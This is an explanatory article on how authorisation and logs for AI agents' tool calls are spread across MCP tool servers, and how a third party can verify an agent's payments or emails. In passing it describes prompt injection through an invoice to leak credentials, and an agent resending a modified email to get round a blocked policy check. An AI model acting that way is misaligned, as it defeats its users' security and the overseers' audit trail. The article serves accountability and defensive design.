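# Verifying what AI agents were authorised to do when rules and logs are spread across tool servers

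## How an agent's tool call is authorised and recorded

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. The model chooses an action, software performs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Many of these actions take effect on computers that other organisations run. For example, an agent may send email through a mail provider or pay a bill through a payment company, using authority that a person or firm has delegated to it. When a payment later looks wrong, or when somebody has to sign off the accounts, they need to establish whether the agent had permission to pay. This requires both the rules that applied and the logs of what happened, which are usually spread across several organisations.

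A tool server is a program that receives an agent's requests. It offers a set of actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, and often belongs to a different party from the agent.

In an invented example, a firm's purchasing agent acts for Ana, an employee who buys supplies. The firm runs the agent and a document server, which holds orders and invoices. One outside company runs a bank-transfer server and another runs a card server. Version 3 of the firm's payment policy requires every payment to go to a supplier on the firm's list, have a person's approval and be at most €7,000. Payments through the two servers may total at most €10,000 a day. The firm has given both payment companies its supplier list and the per-payment rule, so either server can refuse a single payment that breaks it. The daily limit appears only in the firm's own policy. If the agent sends one supplier €6,200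 by bank transfer and pays another €4,500 by card on the same day, each server has good reason to accept its payment, but the firm ends the day €700 over its limit.

### From Ana's request to the payment server

Ana asks the agent to pay an invoice from a paper supplier. Her request goes to the harness, the software that runs the model, makes its tool calls and usually writes the agent's log. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft since adopted by an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group, describes the loop that follows. The harness gives the model the request, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier results. The model's output selects a tool. The harness calls that tool, adds the result to the model's context and repeats the process until the task is done. The model never contacts the payment server directly,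 and the draft forbids giving it access to the agent's credentials, because an instruction hidden in an invoice, for example, could lead it to disclose them.

The loop runs at least twice for Ana's request. The first call fetches the invoice from the document server, and the second requests a payment of €6,200 from the bank-transfer server.

Both calls use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the widely used standard by which agents find and call tools. Its main software kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month in July 2026, according to the project's announcement of its current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the harness, which it calls the "host", opens a separate client for each server. The harness keeps the full conversation, and no server should be able to inspect another. This helps protect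 privacy, but it also means that the card company learns nothing about the bank transfer, and that the harness is the only program involved with access to the whole task.

The payment call might look like this, leaving out some housekeeping fields:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_transfer",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "S-114",
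      "amount_eur": 6200,
      "invoice": "INV-0312"
    }
  }
}
```

Nothing here identifies Ana, her approval or the version of the policy. The evidence of authority has to travel separately.

### The grant and its token

An agent gets permission to call a tool through OAuth, the standard that also lets a budgeting app read someone's bank transactions without having their bank password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) uses a similar example. The account holder logs in at the bank's own authorisation server and approves the access, and the server issues the app an access token, a credential limited in scope and lifetime. The recorded permission is called the grant, and the token usually carries it. The account holder can withdraw one app's access without affecting the others.

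An authorisation server may belong to the same organisation as the tool server or to a separate one. In Ana's case each payment company runs its own. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lays down roughly this sequence for a first connection:

1. The harness sends a request without a token. The payment server refuses it and points to a description of how to get access.
2. The harness reads there which authorisation server to use.
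3. It opens that server's page in Ana's browser, naming the payment server for which it wants a token.
4. Ana logs in and approves. The authorisation server sends a short-lived code back through the browser.
5. The harness exchanges the code for an access token.
6. It repeats the original request with the token attached, and attaches the token to every request after that.

The payment server must check that the authorisation server issued the token specifically for it, so a token issued for the bank-transfer server will not work at the card server. All this applies only to servers that use the scheme, because authorisation is optional in MCP. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that each server's developers define their own access checks.

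### Deciding and enforcing

A valid token does not always prove that a call is within the user's limits. In OAuth's basic design, as Hardt and colleagues explain, the authorisation server evaluates the policy when it creates the token, and afterwards the tool server need only validate the token. This works well for a permission such as "may read the transaction history" but badly for a limit of €7,000, because the amount appears only in the call, perhaps hours after Ana logged in. A token with the scope "may make payments" would cover a transfer of €62,000 as well as one of €6,200. Kasselman and colleagues describe a narrower kind of token, bound to one transaction and its details, and also allow for tool servers that apply their own policy to each request, as the two payment servers in Ana's case do.

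A tool server normally splits authorisation between two components, known as the policy enforcement point and the policy decision point. The enforcement point intercepts each incoming call before it takes effect, sends a request to the decision point, and lets the call through or stops it according to the decision. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises this exchange. The two components can be separate products, so a "deny" logged by the decision point does not show that the enforcement point stopped the call.

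The decision point is usually a policy engine, software that takes a request, a policy and supporting data and returns allow or deny. Cedar, an open-source policy language with its own engine, is a good example because Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, set out its logic precisely. A request names a principal (who), an action, a resource (on what) and a context of further facts. The engine returns *allow* if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does. In every other case it returns *deny*, so a request that no policy mentions fails. The firm's per-payment rule could read:

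```
permit(
  principal == Agent::"purchasing-agent",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource in SupplierList::"approved"
)
when {
  context.person_approved &&
  context.amount_eur <= 7000
};
```

The Cedar engine returns *allow* when supplier S-114 is on the list, an approval is in place and the amount is 6,200. Cedar policies are separate from the application's code, so an outsider can read the rule without reading the program. But the engine cannot check whether `person_approved` is accurate. It uses whatever value the payment server passes in, so the decision's reliability depends on where that value came from.

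Many harnesses ask the user to confirm a sensitive call in the chat window, and log the click. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept this alone as authorisation. They require the confirmation to be tied to a verifiable grant from the authorisation server, which can ask the user directly, for instance through a phone notification. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with a constructed example. A firm requires a person's approval, recorded as a grant, for each external email with an attachment. The agent's interface logs a confirmation under the user's account, and the mail gateway logs the delivery, but the authorisation server's log, complete for the period, contains no matching grant. The email therefore violated the policy, whatever the user meant by the click. The confirmation is also not independent evidence of approval, because it was written by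 the interface of the agent under examination.

In Ana's case, the relevant company's authorisation server asks for her approval on her phone before each payment. It records her approval as a further grant that names the supplier and the amount, and the payment server sets `person_approved` from that grant.

### Who writes which log

By the time the supplier has its money, several parties have had the chance to write something down.

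| Writer | Run by | What its log can show about the €6,200 transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Ana's firm | Ana's request, the model's choice of tool, the call as sent, the reply |
| Document server | Ana's firm | The agent's retrieval of the invoice |
| Authorisation server | Bank-transfer company | Ana's login, what she approved and when, when the grant expired |
| Policy engine | Bank-transfer company | The facts it received, the policy version, allow or deny |
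| Payment server | Bank-transfer company | The call as it arrived, and the order sent to the bank |
| Bank | The bank | The movement of money |

The policy engine's entry is a decision record, which logs one policy decision, ideally with its inputs, the policy version and the result. The bank's entry may be less useful than it looks because, as Huang and colleagues note, the systems behind an MCP server generally see only that server's identity, not the agent that started the request.

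The table lists what each record can show, but an actual record may show less. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients log tool use for audit, but its list of security duties for servers includes access controls and not logging. Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for an audit event that includes the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the action, the decision, the time and a correlation identifier, which lets a reader match entries from different logs. Zhao points out that this minimum omits the arguments that determine an action's effect. An entry that meets it could read "purchasing agent, for Ana, bank-transfer server, pay, allowed", without the €6,200 amount or the supplier, so nobody could use it to check whether the payment was within the €7,000 limit.

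Authentication, authorisation, logging and verification are easy to confuse. Authentication establishes who is calling, for example that the request really comes from the firm's harness, or that the person at the login page is Ana. Authorisation determines whether that caller may make this payment. Hardt and colleagues stress that OAuth handles only authorisation and needs a companion protocol to authenticate users. Logging records either of these steps, or the payment itself. Verification comes afterwards, when someone uses the records to check whether the payment complied with the policy. Because logging is separate from authorisation, an authorised payment may go unrecorded, and a thorough log may include a payment that nobody authorised.

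### What signatures and hash chains prove

Operators often describe their logs as signed or tamper-proof, and the two techniques behind such claims prove something fairly specific.

A digital signature is a value computed from a record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. If someone later changes €6,200 to €2,600, the check fails. A valid signature does not show that the record was true when it was signed. If a harness wrongly logs "approved by Ana" and signs the entry, the signature is still valid.

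A hash chain protects the order and content of a whole log. A hash function $H$ turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same one. Each entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint that also takes in the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $\|$ means "joined to". Suppose entry 41 in the harness's log is the bank transfer and entry 42 the card payment. If someone alters entry 41, $h_{41}$ changes, and so do $h_{42}$ and every later fingerprint.

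The weak point is that whoever holds the log can rewrite it. Ana's firm runs the harness and has its signing key, so it could delete entry 42, recompute the chain from there and sign the result. The shortened log would pass every check. To catch this, somebody outside the firm must have kept an earlier fingerprint, known as a checkpoint, that does not match the rewritten chain. One way to keep checkpoints outside the operator's control is to use a transparency log, an append-only log whose history can be proved unaltered.

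Checkpoints cannot reveal a payment that the harness never logged, because the chain links the bank transfer directly to the next logged entry and shows no gap. Zhao proves the general point under a simple model in which the audited party can omit actions from its own log but cannot tamper with other parties' records. If a forbidden action could have happened without leaving a mark in those other records, signatures, chains and checkpoints over the audited party's own entries cannot prove that every action complied.

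### Who does the checking

A third-party verifier is a person or body that checks an action without having run the agent or the tool server. It may be a customer with a complaint. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Three agents handled the booking (the traveller's own, the booking agency's and the airline's), and the traveller cannot claim a refund without knowing which was at fault. The verifier may also be an auditor or a regulator, since rules such as the American Sarbanes–Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive require companies to show who authorised a transaction. For Ana's firm, it could be a court, if the firm tries to recover the money, or an insurer deciding whether its policy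 covers an unauthorised transfer.

None of them can rely on the firm's word alone, because the firm wrote the payment policy, runs the harness, holds the signing key and may bear the loss if the agent broke the rules. Even without fraud, a crash at the wrong moment can lose log entries. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that records itself can produce useful operating data, but cannot by itself give a third party non-repudiation, meaning a record that its author cannot later disown. In their design, the user's side, the agent and the service each record their own behaviour, and the service logs the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported.

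The payment companies are not neutral either, since one that let through a transfer to an unlisted supplier has reason to prefer a vague log. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes that the verifier map who deploys, pays, hosts and can give instructions to whom, and check the map against contracts and payment records. Such a map would show that Ana's firm pays both payment companies but has no access to their logs, which makes their records much stronger evidence than a second copy of the harness's. The records still depend on the companies' willingness to write them. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude across all the roles.

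## How rules and logs come to be scattered across tool servers

Before judging any payment, a third-party verifier needs a list of who holds each rule that applied, who holds each record of what happened, and what each record leaves out. Without this list, the verifier cannot tell whether an absent log entry has gone missing or was never meant to be written. To make the list for the purchasing agent's payments, the verifier must question at least Ana's firm and the two payment companies. MCP offers little help, because it leaves most decisions about access control and logging to each server's developers.

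### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol's OAuth rules cover servers that an agent reaches over the web. Even there, authorisation is optional, and a server that offers it "should" follow the rules, which is weaker than "must". Other servers run on the same machine as the harness and exchange messages with it directly. For these, the protocol advises against the OAuth sequence and has the server take its credentials from the environment, meaning settings supplied by whoever starts the program. If the credential is a fixed key, no authorisation server takes part and nobody records a grant.

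The Model Context Protocol also requires every server to have "proper access controls", but does not define them. One payment server might check each payment against a policy while another checks only that the caller has a key, and both developers could believe they comply.

The requirements used to be looser still. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, recalls that the original version of November 2024 did not mention where a server should keep its credentials. Later revisions tightened the rules in stages:

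- **March 2025:** OAuth entered the protocol, as Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes.
- **June 2025:** The changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025) gave tool servers the role of checking tokens that an authorisation server issues. Clients now had to name the server for which they wanted a token, so that a malicious server could not obtain one that worked elsewhere.
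- **November 2025:** Consent in steps arrived, according to that revision's changelog from the Model Context Protocol (2025). An agent can start with few permissions and ask for more when a call needs them.
- **July 2026:** The current version forbids a client to reuse its credentials with a different authorisation server, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists among its changes. The Model Context Protocol project has made only minor changes since.

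A verifier therefore has to find out which version each server was running on the day in question. Since July 2026 every request carries its protocol version, so a server that keeps whole requests also has a record of the version. A different difficulty arises when a user grants consent in steps. Suppose Ana first let the agent read the account balance and a week later let it make payments. The client has to keep track of the permissions it has collected, while a server that refuses a call only has to list the permissions that call requires. The harness and the authorisation server then hold the history of what the agent was allowed to do, and the payment server may have none of it.

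The Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) defines MCP logging as messages a server can send the client about the server's operation, such as a failed database connection. These messages are not an audit log. The client has to ask for them on each request, and the server may still send none. They go to the harness, which belongs to the party under examination, and must not contain personal identifying information, so "approved by Ana" could not appear in one.

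The Model Context Protocol project is retiring even this feature. It has accepted a proposal in which its maintainers argue that standard logging tools do the job better and that the feature adds more complexity than value. A future version can remove the feature on or after 28 July 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) register of retired features. Developers should instead write to their program's own error output or use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The Model Context Protocol guide for Python developers confirms that the protocol has no replacement. A verifier loses little, since the feature was meant for debugging, but any audit log will have to come from outside the protocol.

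The removal of sessions matters more. Before July 2026, a server could use a session identifier to group the calls that one client made over a connection. The new version has no session identifiers, so any copy of a server can answer any request, but two payments in the same task no longer share an identifier of this kind in the server's log. Clients should identify themselves on each request, but they do so with the name and version of their software, which they fill in themselves.

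Request numbers don't show which requests belong to the same action. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must send the request again under a new number. It also needs a new number when it answers a question that the server asked during the call. The bank-transfer server could therefore log two requests for €6,200 under unrelated numbers when Ana wanted one payment.

The same version did standardise the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this lets a single trace follow a call from the harness through the tool server to whatever that server calls next, but only if each party passes the identifier on and records it.

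### How servers identify their callers

Surveys differ widely on how many servers use OAuth, partly because they measured different things. Skverer, a researcher at the security company Astrix, collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub in 2025 and found that 53% of servers relied on fixed keys or access tokens and only 8.5% on OAuth. These figures are rough because an AI model classified each project from its introductory README file, without looking at the code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, and the model labelled the credentials of 26.4% of servers "unknown". Astrix also sells a product for managing such credentials.

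Skverer was mostly counting the credentials a tool server uses to reach the service behind it, such as GitHub or a database, not those an agent uses to log in to the tool server. Trail of Bits points out that many of those services do not support OAuth, so a tool server may need a fixed key for them even if it checks its own callers strictly.

Two later surveys looked at live servers on the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 of them in May. About 30% used OAuth and 29% used fixed keys or tokens, and many of the others let anyone use their tools. *Exposed by Design* (2026), from August, found OAuth on only 34 of the 414 servers tested in operation. I would not infer a trend from these two surveys.

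Researchers can test a server more fully when it doesn't require a login, so the smaller sample may over-represent open servers.

A fixed key proves only that the caller had the key. If five agents share it, a verifier cannot tell them apart in the server's log, and there is no grant that specifies a user, a set of permissions or an expiry date.

### One approval for every caller

A server may authorise its user properly and still be unable to identify which agent is calling. In March 2026, Huang and colleagues looked for this problem in the code of 6,137 open-source Python, JavaScript and TypeScript servers from two existing collections. Their software finds where an incoming tool call starts to run, follows the paths from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for an authorisation check along the way. If the code contains a check that may not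 apply to every call, the software runs the server and tests whether some calls succeed under an earlier approval.

The study describes three patterns:

- **No check:** the server carries out any call that reaches it.
- **One check for the whole server:** the server obtains authorisation once, stores the result and reuses it for later calls, whoever sends them.
- **A check tied to the caller:** a new agent needs a new authorisation.

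The counts do not match these patterns exactly. The study found insecure authorisation in 2,846 servers (46.4%). It found no check in 1,279 servers and a single stored approval in 242. Another 1,639 checked during operation but relied on information held in memory or applied the checks unevenly. These three figures add up to more than 2,846, evidently because one server can fall into several classes. The study rated 2,554 servers secure, which leaves 737 in neither group, so about 53% of the servers it classified were insecure.

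Huang and colleagues say that reusing a stored approval is more common than having no check. Their counts support this only if most of the 1,639 servers in the middle category also reuse stored approvals. They give no separate count for checks tied to the caller. In their table, "secure" means that the server enforces authorisation on each call, which it could do with a key that several agents share.

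Most of these projects are small, and 5,246 of them had no more than about 50 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, so the figures may not represent what a payment company runs. But popular servers did not seem to be more secure, as only 35% of the classified servers with over 1,000 stars were secure.

To see what a stored approval does to the evidence, suppose the bank-transfer server worked this way. Ana logs in at 9:00 through the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent requests a transfer at 9:05, and at 9:40 another of the firm's agents, which books travel, requests one too. The server's log might read:

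```
09:00  authorised  account=anas-firm
09:05  transfer    payee=S-114  amount=6200  result=ok
09:40  transfer    payee=T-020  amount=1900  result=ok
```

The server made its only authorisation decision at 9:00, before either request existed, so the decision cannot have depended on the sender, the payee or the amount. At 9:05 and 9:40 it checked only that an approval was stored. A verifier can show that some approval existed at 9:40, but not that Ana gave it to the travel agent or meant it to cover that payment. The bank cannot tell who sent either order, because both reach it under the server's own identity. A more detailed log would help only if the server also identified its callers.

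Huang and colleagues found real servers for Slack and for Amazon's cloud-cost data that log in once at start-up with powerful credentials and use them for every caller. They proposed that a server open a separate session at the start of each connection and store the caller's identity with it. Four months later, MCP removed both sessions and the exchange that opened each connection. A server on the current version has to identify the caller from the credentials on each request instead, which is better for verification as long as the server records that identity.

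### Logs that do not fit together

Rules and logs can be scattered even within a single company. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes large organisations that went from no MCP servers to dozens within a year, with each team making its own choices. Some servers had no authentication because their developers considered them internal, some shared one key among all callers, and a few used OAuth in full. Each server also "logged differently, if at all". Staff had to match incompatible logs from a dozen systems to find out which user had called a tool on a given day, and on whose behalf.

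The access rules were just as scattered. When an employee left, someone had to contact every server team to withdraw that person's access. A verifier who wanted to know whether a former employee's agent still had permission on a particular date would also have to contact every team.

One of the paper's examples, a server for office software, shows why it is hard to tell on whose behalf a call was made. An employee's assistant calls the server to summarise the employee's mail. An overnight program calls the same server to compile a calendar digest, using a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If the log records only the tool and the time, nobody can tell later whether a person was behind the call. Kumar and colleagues were explaining why they built a gateway, a single service through which all calls pass. They give no measurements of the earlier disorder, but their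 account fits what the surveys found.

A log can also record every call and still be of little use. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. US law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific reasons, so the company had to be able to reconstruct each decision from its case number. The tool-call logs existed, but nobody could trace their entries to cases. An internal audit found this, not a security test.

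None of the agent frameworks in that deployment adequately recorded each decision, so the company had to build additional infrastructure. Its main evidence had to come from the messages between agents rather than the calls to the model, because one agent retrieved the documents, another drew conclusions from them and a third combined the results. Including a case number in every call takes little work when developers first design a tool, but adding it later can mean changing the tool and everything that calls it, and the entries already in the log will still lack the number.

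Guda and colleagues also found an out-of-date policy in the store where the agents looked up their rules. The old policy led the agents to keep demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Ana's firm runs a similar risk because it has given both payment companies copies of its supplier list. If the firm removes a supplier on Monday and the card company loads the new list on Wednesday, a card payment to that supplier on Tuesday breaks the firm's rule but passes the card company's check.

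### An inventory for the purchasing agent

Suppose the verifier asks each operator what its servers record and gets the answers below. The firm built the document server for internal use, and all its agents use the same key to access it.

| Server | Operator | Rule it applies | Log fields | Missing fields | Question left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document server | Ana's firm | Any program with the shared key may read orders and invoices | Time, document, key | Agent, user, task | Which of the firm's agents read the invoice? |
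| Bank-transfer server | Bank-transfer company | Listed supplier, a person's approval, at most €7,000 | Time, agent, supplier, amount, invoice, approval number, policy version, decision | Task, payments made elsewhere | Which request from Ana led to the transfer, and what had the firm already paid that day? |
| Card server | Card company | Listed supplier, a person's approval, at most €7,000 | Time, firm's account, supplier, amount, decision | Agent, approval number, policy version | Which approval and which supplier list did the server use? |
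| Authorisation servers | One at each payment company | Only named employees may approve payments | Time, user, supplier, amount, approval number | The payment that used the approval | Did one approval serve for two payments? |

The bank-transfer server's approval number makes up for the gap in its authorisation server's log, because the verifier can use it to look up the approval behind each transfer. Card payments have no equivalent, so if the card company's records show two payments of €4,500 to one supplier and a single approval for that amount, the verifier can tell that one payment lacked approval, but not which.

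The €10,000 daily limit, which is the rule the agent broke, does not appear in the table. No server applies it, so there is no decision record to request. The verifier has to get the rule from the firm and the amounts from both payment companies.

### The case for keeping them apart

Some of this scatter is useful. The payment server is well placed to enforce a rule because it can refuse the order before any money moves. It also checks the amount it received, which may differ from what a faulty or compromised harness reports sending. If the €7,000 check ran only in the harness, anyone who took over the harness could switch the check off.

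Separate credentials limit the damage from a theft, because someone who steals the agent's token for the card server cannot use it to make bank transfers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also forbids a tool server to accept a token meant for another service and pass it along. MCP's *Security Best Practices* (2025) lists accountability as one reason, since a server that does so may be unable to tell its clients apart. A central service that held the credentials for every server would simplify the inventory, but an intruder who broke into it could reach all of those servers.

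Separation also keeps sensitive information from collecting in one place. The bank-transfer company does not need the firm's card payments, its invoices or Ana's conversation with the agent. A combined log could hold all of these, along with prices and staff names, and one leak would expose everything. MCP's ban on personal information in log messages reflects a similar concern, but it covers only messages a server sends to a client, so a payment company can still record in its own log who approved a payment.

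A verifier can often preserve much of this privacy by requesting only the data each check requires. To check the daily limit, it needs both companies to provide the time and amount of each of the firm's payments that day, but not the invoices or the conversation that led to them.

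## Stating the claim and the evidence that would settle it

A verifier can decide which data to request only when it knows exactly which claim it is checking. "The agent was authorised" is too vague, because it leaves out who gave the permission, under which rule and for which actions. Applied to Ana's €6,200 bank transfer, it could mean at least three things:

- Ana approved the transfer on her phone.
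- The bank-transfer company's policy engine returned *allow*.
- The transfer complied with the firm's whole payment policy, including the daily limit.

On the day the agent also paid €4,500 by card, the first two were true, but the firm still went €700 over its limit. The firm could honestly tell its auditor that the agent was authorised, meaning that Ana had approved both payments, but the auditor could take this to mean that the payments complied with the policy.

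Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on customers' behalf, have been in court over a similar ambiguity. Customers had let the agent into their Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission. In March 2026 a district court barred the agent because Amazon's permission was probably required whatever its customers had agreed to, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (Cooley, 2026). An appeals court lifted the ban in August on the different ground that, under the anti-hacking laws in question, the customer rather than Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon can still argue that the agent broke its terms of service. A purchase can therefore have the customer's permission and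 still breach the shop's terms, so anyone who calls it authorised needs to specify whether they mean by the customer or under the shop's terms.

### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period it covers
3. the records needed, which the verifier must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
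4. the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so no record could settle it. Zhao adapted the list from the questions accountants ask before they agree to check a statement. They ask whether there are suitable criteria to judge it by and whether they can get the evidence.

The parties must settle all four elements before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise, if Ana's firm found that it had spent €10,700 in a day, it could say that the limit was only guidance, or that it had always counted transfers and card payments separately.

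For a claim that every action in scope complied with a policy, Zhao defines three verdicts:

- *Supported* means that the evidence shows the records captured every action in scope, and that each action complied.
- *Contradicted* means that the records establish at least one violation by an action in scope. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the log that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
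- *Undecidable* covers everything else, and the verifier must name the record that is missing.

An auditable claim can still turn out undecidable, for example when a server loses the log that would have settled it.

### One email claim, four states of evidence

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email is sent.

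The new claim is narrower than the old one because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant. Someone who read only the firm's original statement would probably have expected more.

Three logs could settle the claim: the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. Zhao varies what the verifier has from these logs and labels each state with a letter.

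In State A, the only evidence is the agent's configuration, which allows email to any address and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but it contains no emails, so the claim about March cannot be decided.

In State B, all three logs for an email of 4 March match, so the email complied. The authorisation server recorded a person's approval for a particular recipient and attachment at 10:02:11. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14 and cited that approval. One second later, the mail gateway recorded a delivery to the same recipient, and the hash it had computed from the attachment matched the approved one. The claim about March can be established only if every other delivery gives the same result.

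State C repeats the earlier example of a click without a grant, this time for an attachment that the agent emailed to a press address on 6 March. If the authorisation server's log is complete, that email violated P-7 and contradicts the March claim, no matter how many other emails complied.

In State D, the agent's entry for another email names no grant and has no correlation identifier, and the authorisation server has lost its log for that hour in a storage migration. As in State C, nobody can find a grant, but here the lost log may have recorded one. The verdict for this email is therefore undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping, so that the firm does not escape criticism by losing evidence.

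The verdict in State C also depends on when the lost hour fell. If it came before the email to the press address, it might have contained the missing grant, and that email would also be undecidable. If it came afterwards, the verdict stands, because P-7 requires approval before sending.

Zhao invented all these records for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent. To test it, researchers would plant known violations in complete records, delete some fields or logs, and count how often verifiers still reached the correct verdict.

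### Why one exception is enough

The proof behind the verdict in State C starts from Zhao's model, in which the audited party can omit actions but cannot alter other parties' records. It also assumes that the audited party never invents an action and that the independent writers accurately record what passes through their systems. If the records show an action that required a grant, and the complete grant log contains no such grant, then the claim is false in every possible history that fits the records. The action must have happened, because nobody in this model records an action that didn't happen, and the grant cannot have existed, because the complete log would contain it.

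The claim is much harder to support, because a single unrecorded violation would make it false. In Zhao's fifth state, for example, a signed log omits an email that the mail gateway delivered.

The proof depends on the grant log being complete for the whole period in which somebody could have issued a valid grant, which may begin long before the action. If Ana's approvals lasted 30 days, a verifier checking a payment made on 14 October would need the approval log from mid-September onward. If the payment company had accidentally lost a week of that log, a clear violation could become undecidable.

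### Why approval has to cover the arguments

Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click in the chat window without a matching grant, but they acknowledge that the existing method of getting one does not suit confirmations in the middle of a task very well and may need more design work. *Agent Operation Authorization*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF in March 2026, describes one possible sequence, in which the agent sends a proposal to the authorisation server and the server issues a token only after the user logs in there and confirms the proposal. The token can include a reference to the user's original request, which would help a later verifier compare the request with the action.

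Zhao proves that a click in the agent's own window cannot replace this. In one possible history, Ana reads the details of a payment and clicks "approve". In another, she never clicks, but a fault in the harness logs a click. If only the harness records clicks, the verifier receives identical records in both cases. A rule that returned "supported" would be wrong in the second case, so a sound rule cannot return it in either.

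This proof needs one change to the earlier assumptions. In Zhao's model, the audited party never invents an *action*, but its record of an approval is not accepted as evidence unless there is also an independent record of that approval.

The same reasoning applies when an independent server did record an approval but omitted a detail that the policy requires. If the authorisation server logged only "Ana approved a payment", the log would look the same whether she had approved €6,200 to the paper supplier, €620, or a payment to somebody else. The approval has to include the arguments that determine the action's effect. For an email under P-7 these are the recipient and the attachment, and for a payment they are at least the payee and the amount.

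Payment law already contains such a rule. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, which implements the EU's payment services directive, a payer who has to authenticate a remote payment must be made aware of the amount and the payee. The resulting code is specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. OAuth has a suitable format as well. An extension from the IETF lets a client request permission for one particular payment instead of payments in general. For Ana's transfer, the central part of the request could read:

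```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {
    "currency": "EUR",
    "amount": "6200.00"
  },
  "creditorName": "Paper supplier S-114",
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "INV-0312"
}
```

If the authorisation server stores these details with Ana's approval, a verifier can compare them with the payment.

The server that carries out the action should make the same comparison before acting. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, includes an optional permit for one exact call. The permit lists the operation and its arguments, and the software rejects any call that differs. Each permit can be used only once, even if the tool then fails, so the agent needs a new approval to retry. This is inconvenient for the user, but it prevents one approval from covering two payments.

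Agents do not normally produce such evidence. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined the programming interfaces of ten software frameworks for running agents and concluded that none produces an approval record a third party can verify.

### What one missing field can do

A log may contain every action and still be useless for a particular rule. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, divide the evidence for a verdict into five dimensions, each with its own question:

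| Dimension | Question for the verifier |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do, and with which arguments? |
| Lifecycle coverage | What happened around the action, such as retries, refusals and approvals? |
| Policy checkability | Do the records contain enough to decide whether the action complied? |
| Responsibility attribution | Which people and programs led to the action? |
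| Evidence integrity | Could somebody have changed the records? |

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A log that lists every database query but not what the agent asked for covers all the actions, yet nobody could use it to reconstruct any of them. Lifecycle coverage matters when, for example, a policy check blocks an email and the agent sends a modified version. If the log contains only the second email, a possible attempt to get round the policy looks like routine work.

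Nian and colleagues prove a result about when structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, can be decided. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that policy $\pi$ requires, and $\hat{F}(s)$ the set of fields that remain in the records about step $s$. If some required field $f \in F_\pi$ is missing from $\hat{F}(s)$ for every step $s$ that could have supplied it, then $\pi$ is undecidable.

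In the proof, the verifier pools everything the records contain about the relevant steps, because deciding the policy requires all the fields in $F_\pi$. Since $f$ is missing from the record of each step, it is also missing from the pool, and the verifier cannot decide. More entries in the same format would not help. The paper calls this "not a deep result", but it is awkward for developers, because omitting one field from a log's format makes every rule that depends on that field uncheckable.

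The card server's entry for the €4,500 payment is enough to check only one of the firm's four payment rules, the €7,000 limit. The firm's dated supplier list would make it possible to check a second rule, and the day's bank transfers a third. Checking the fourth, the approval rule, requires a record from the card company's authorisation server, but the card entry has no approval number linking it to that record.

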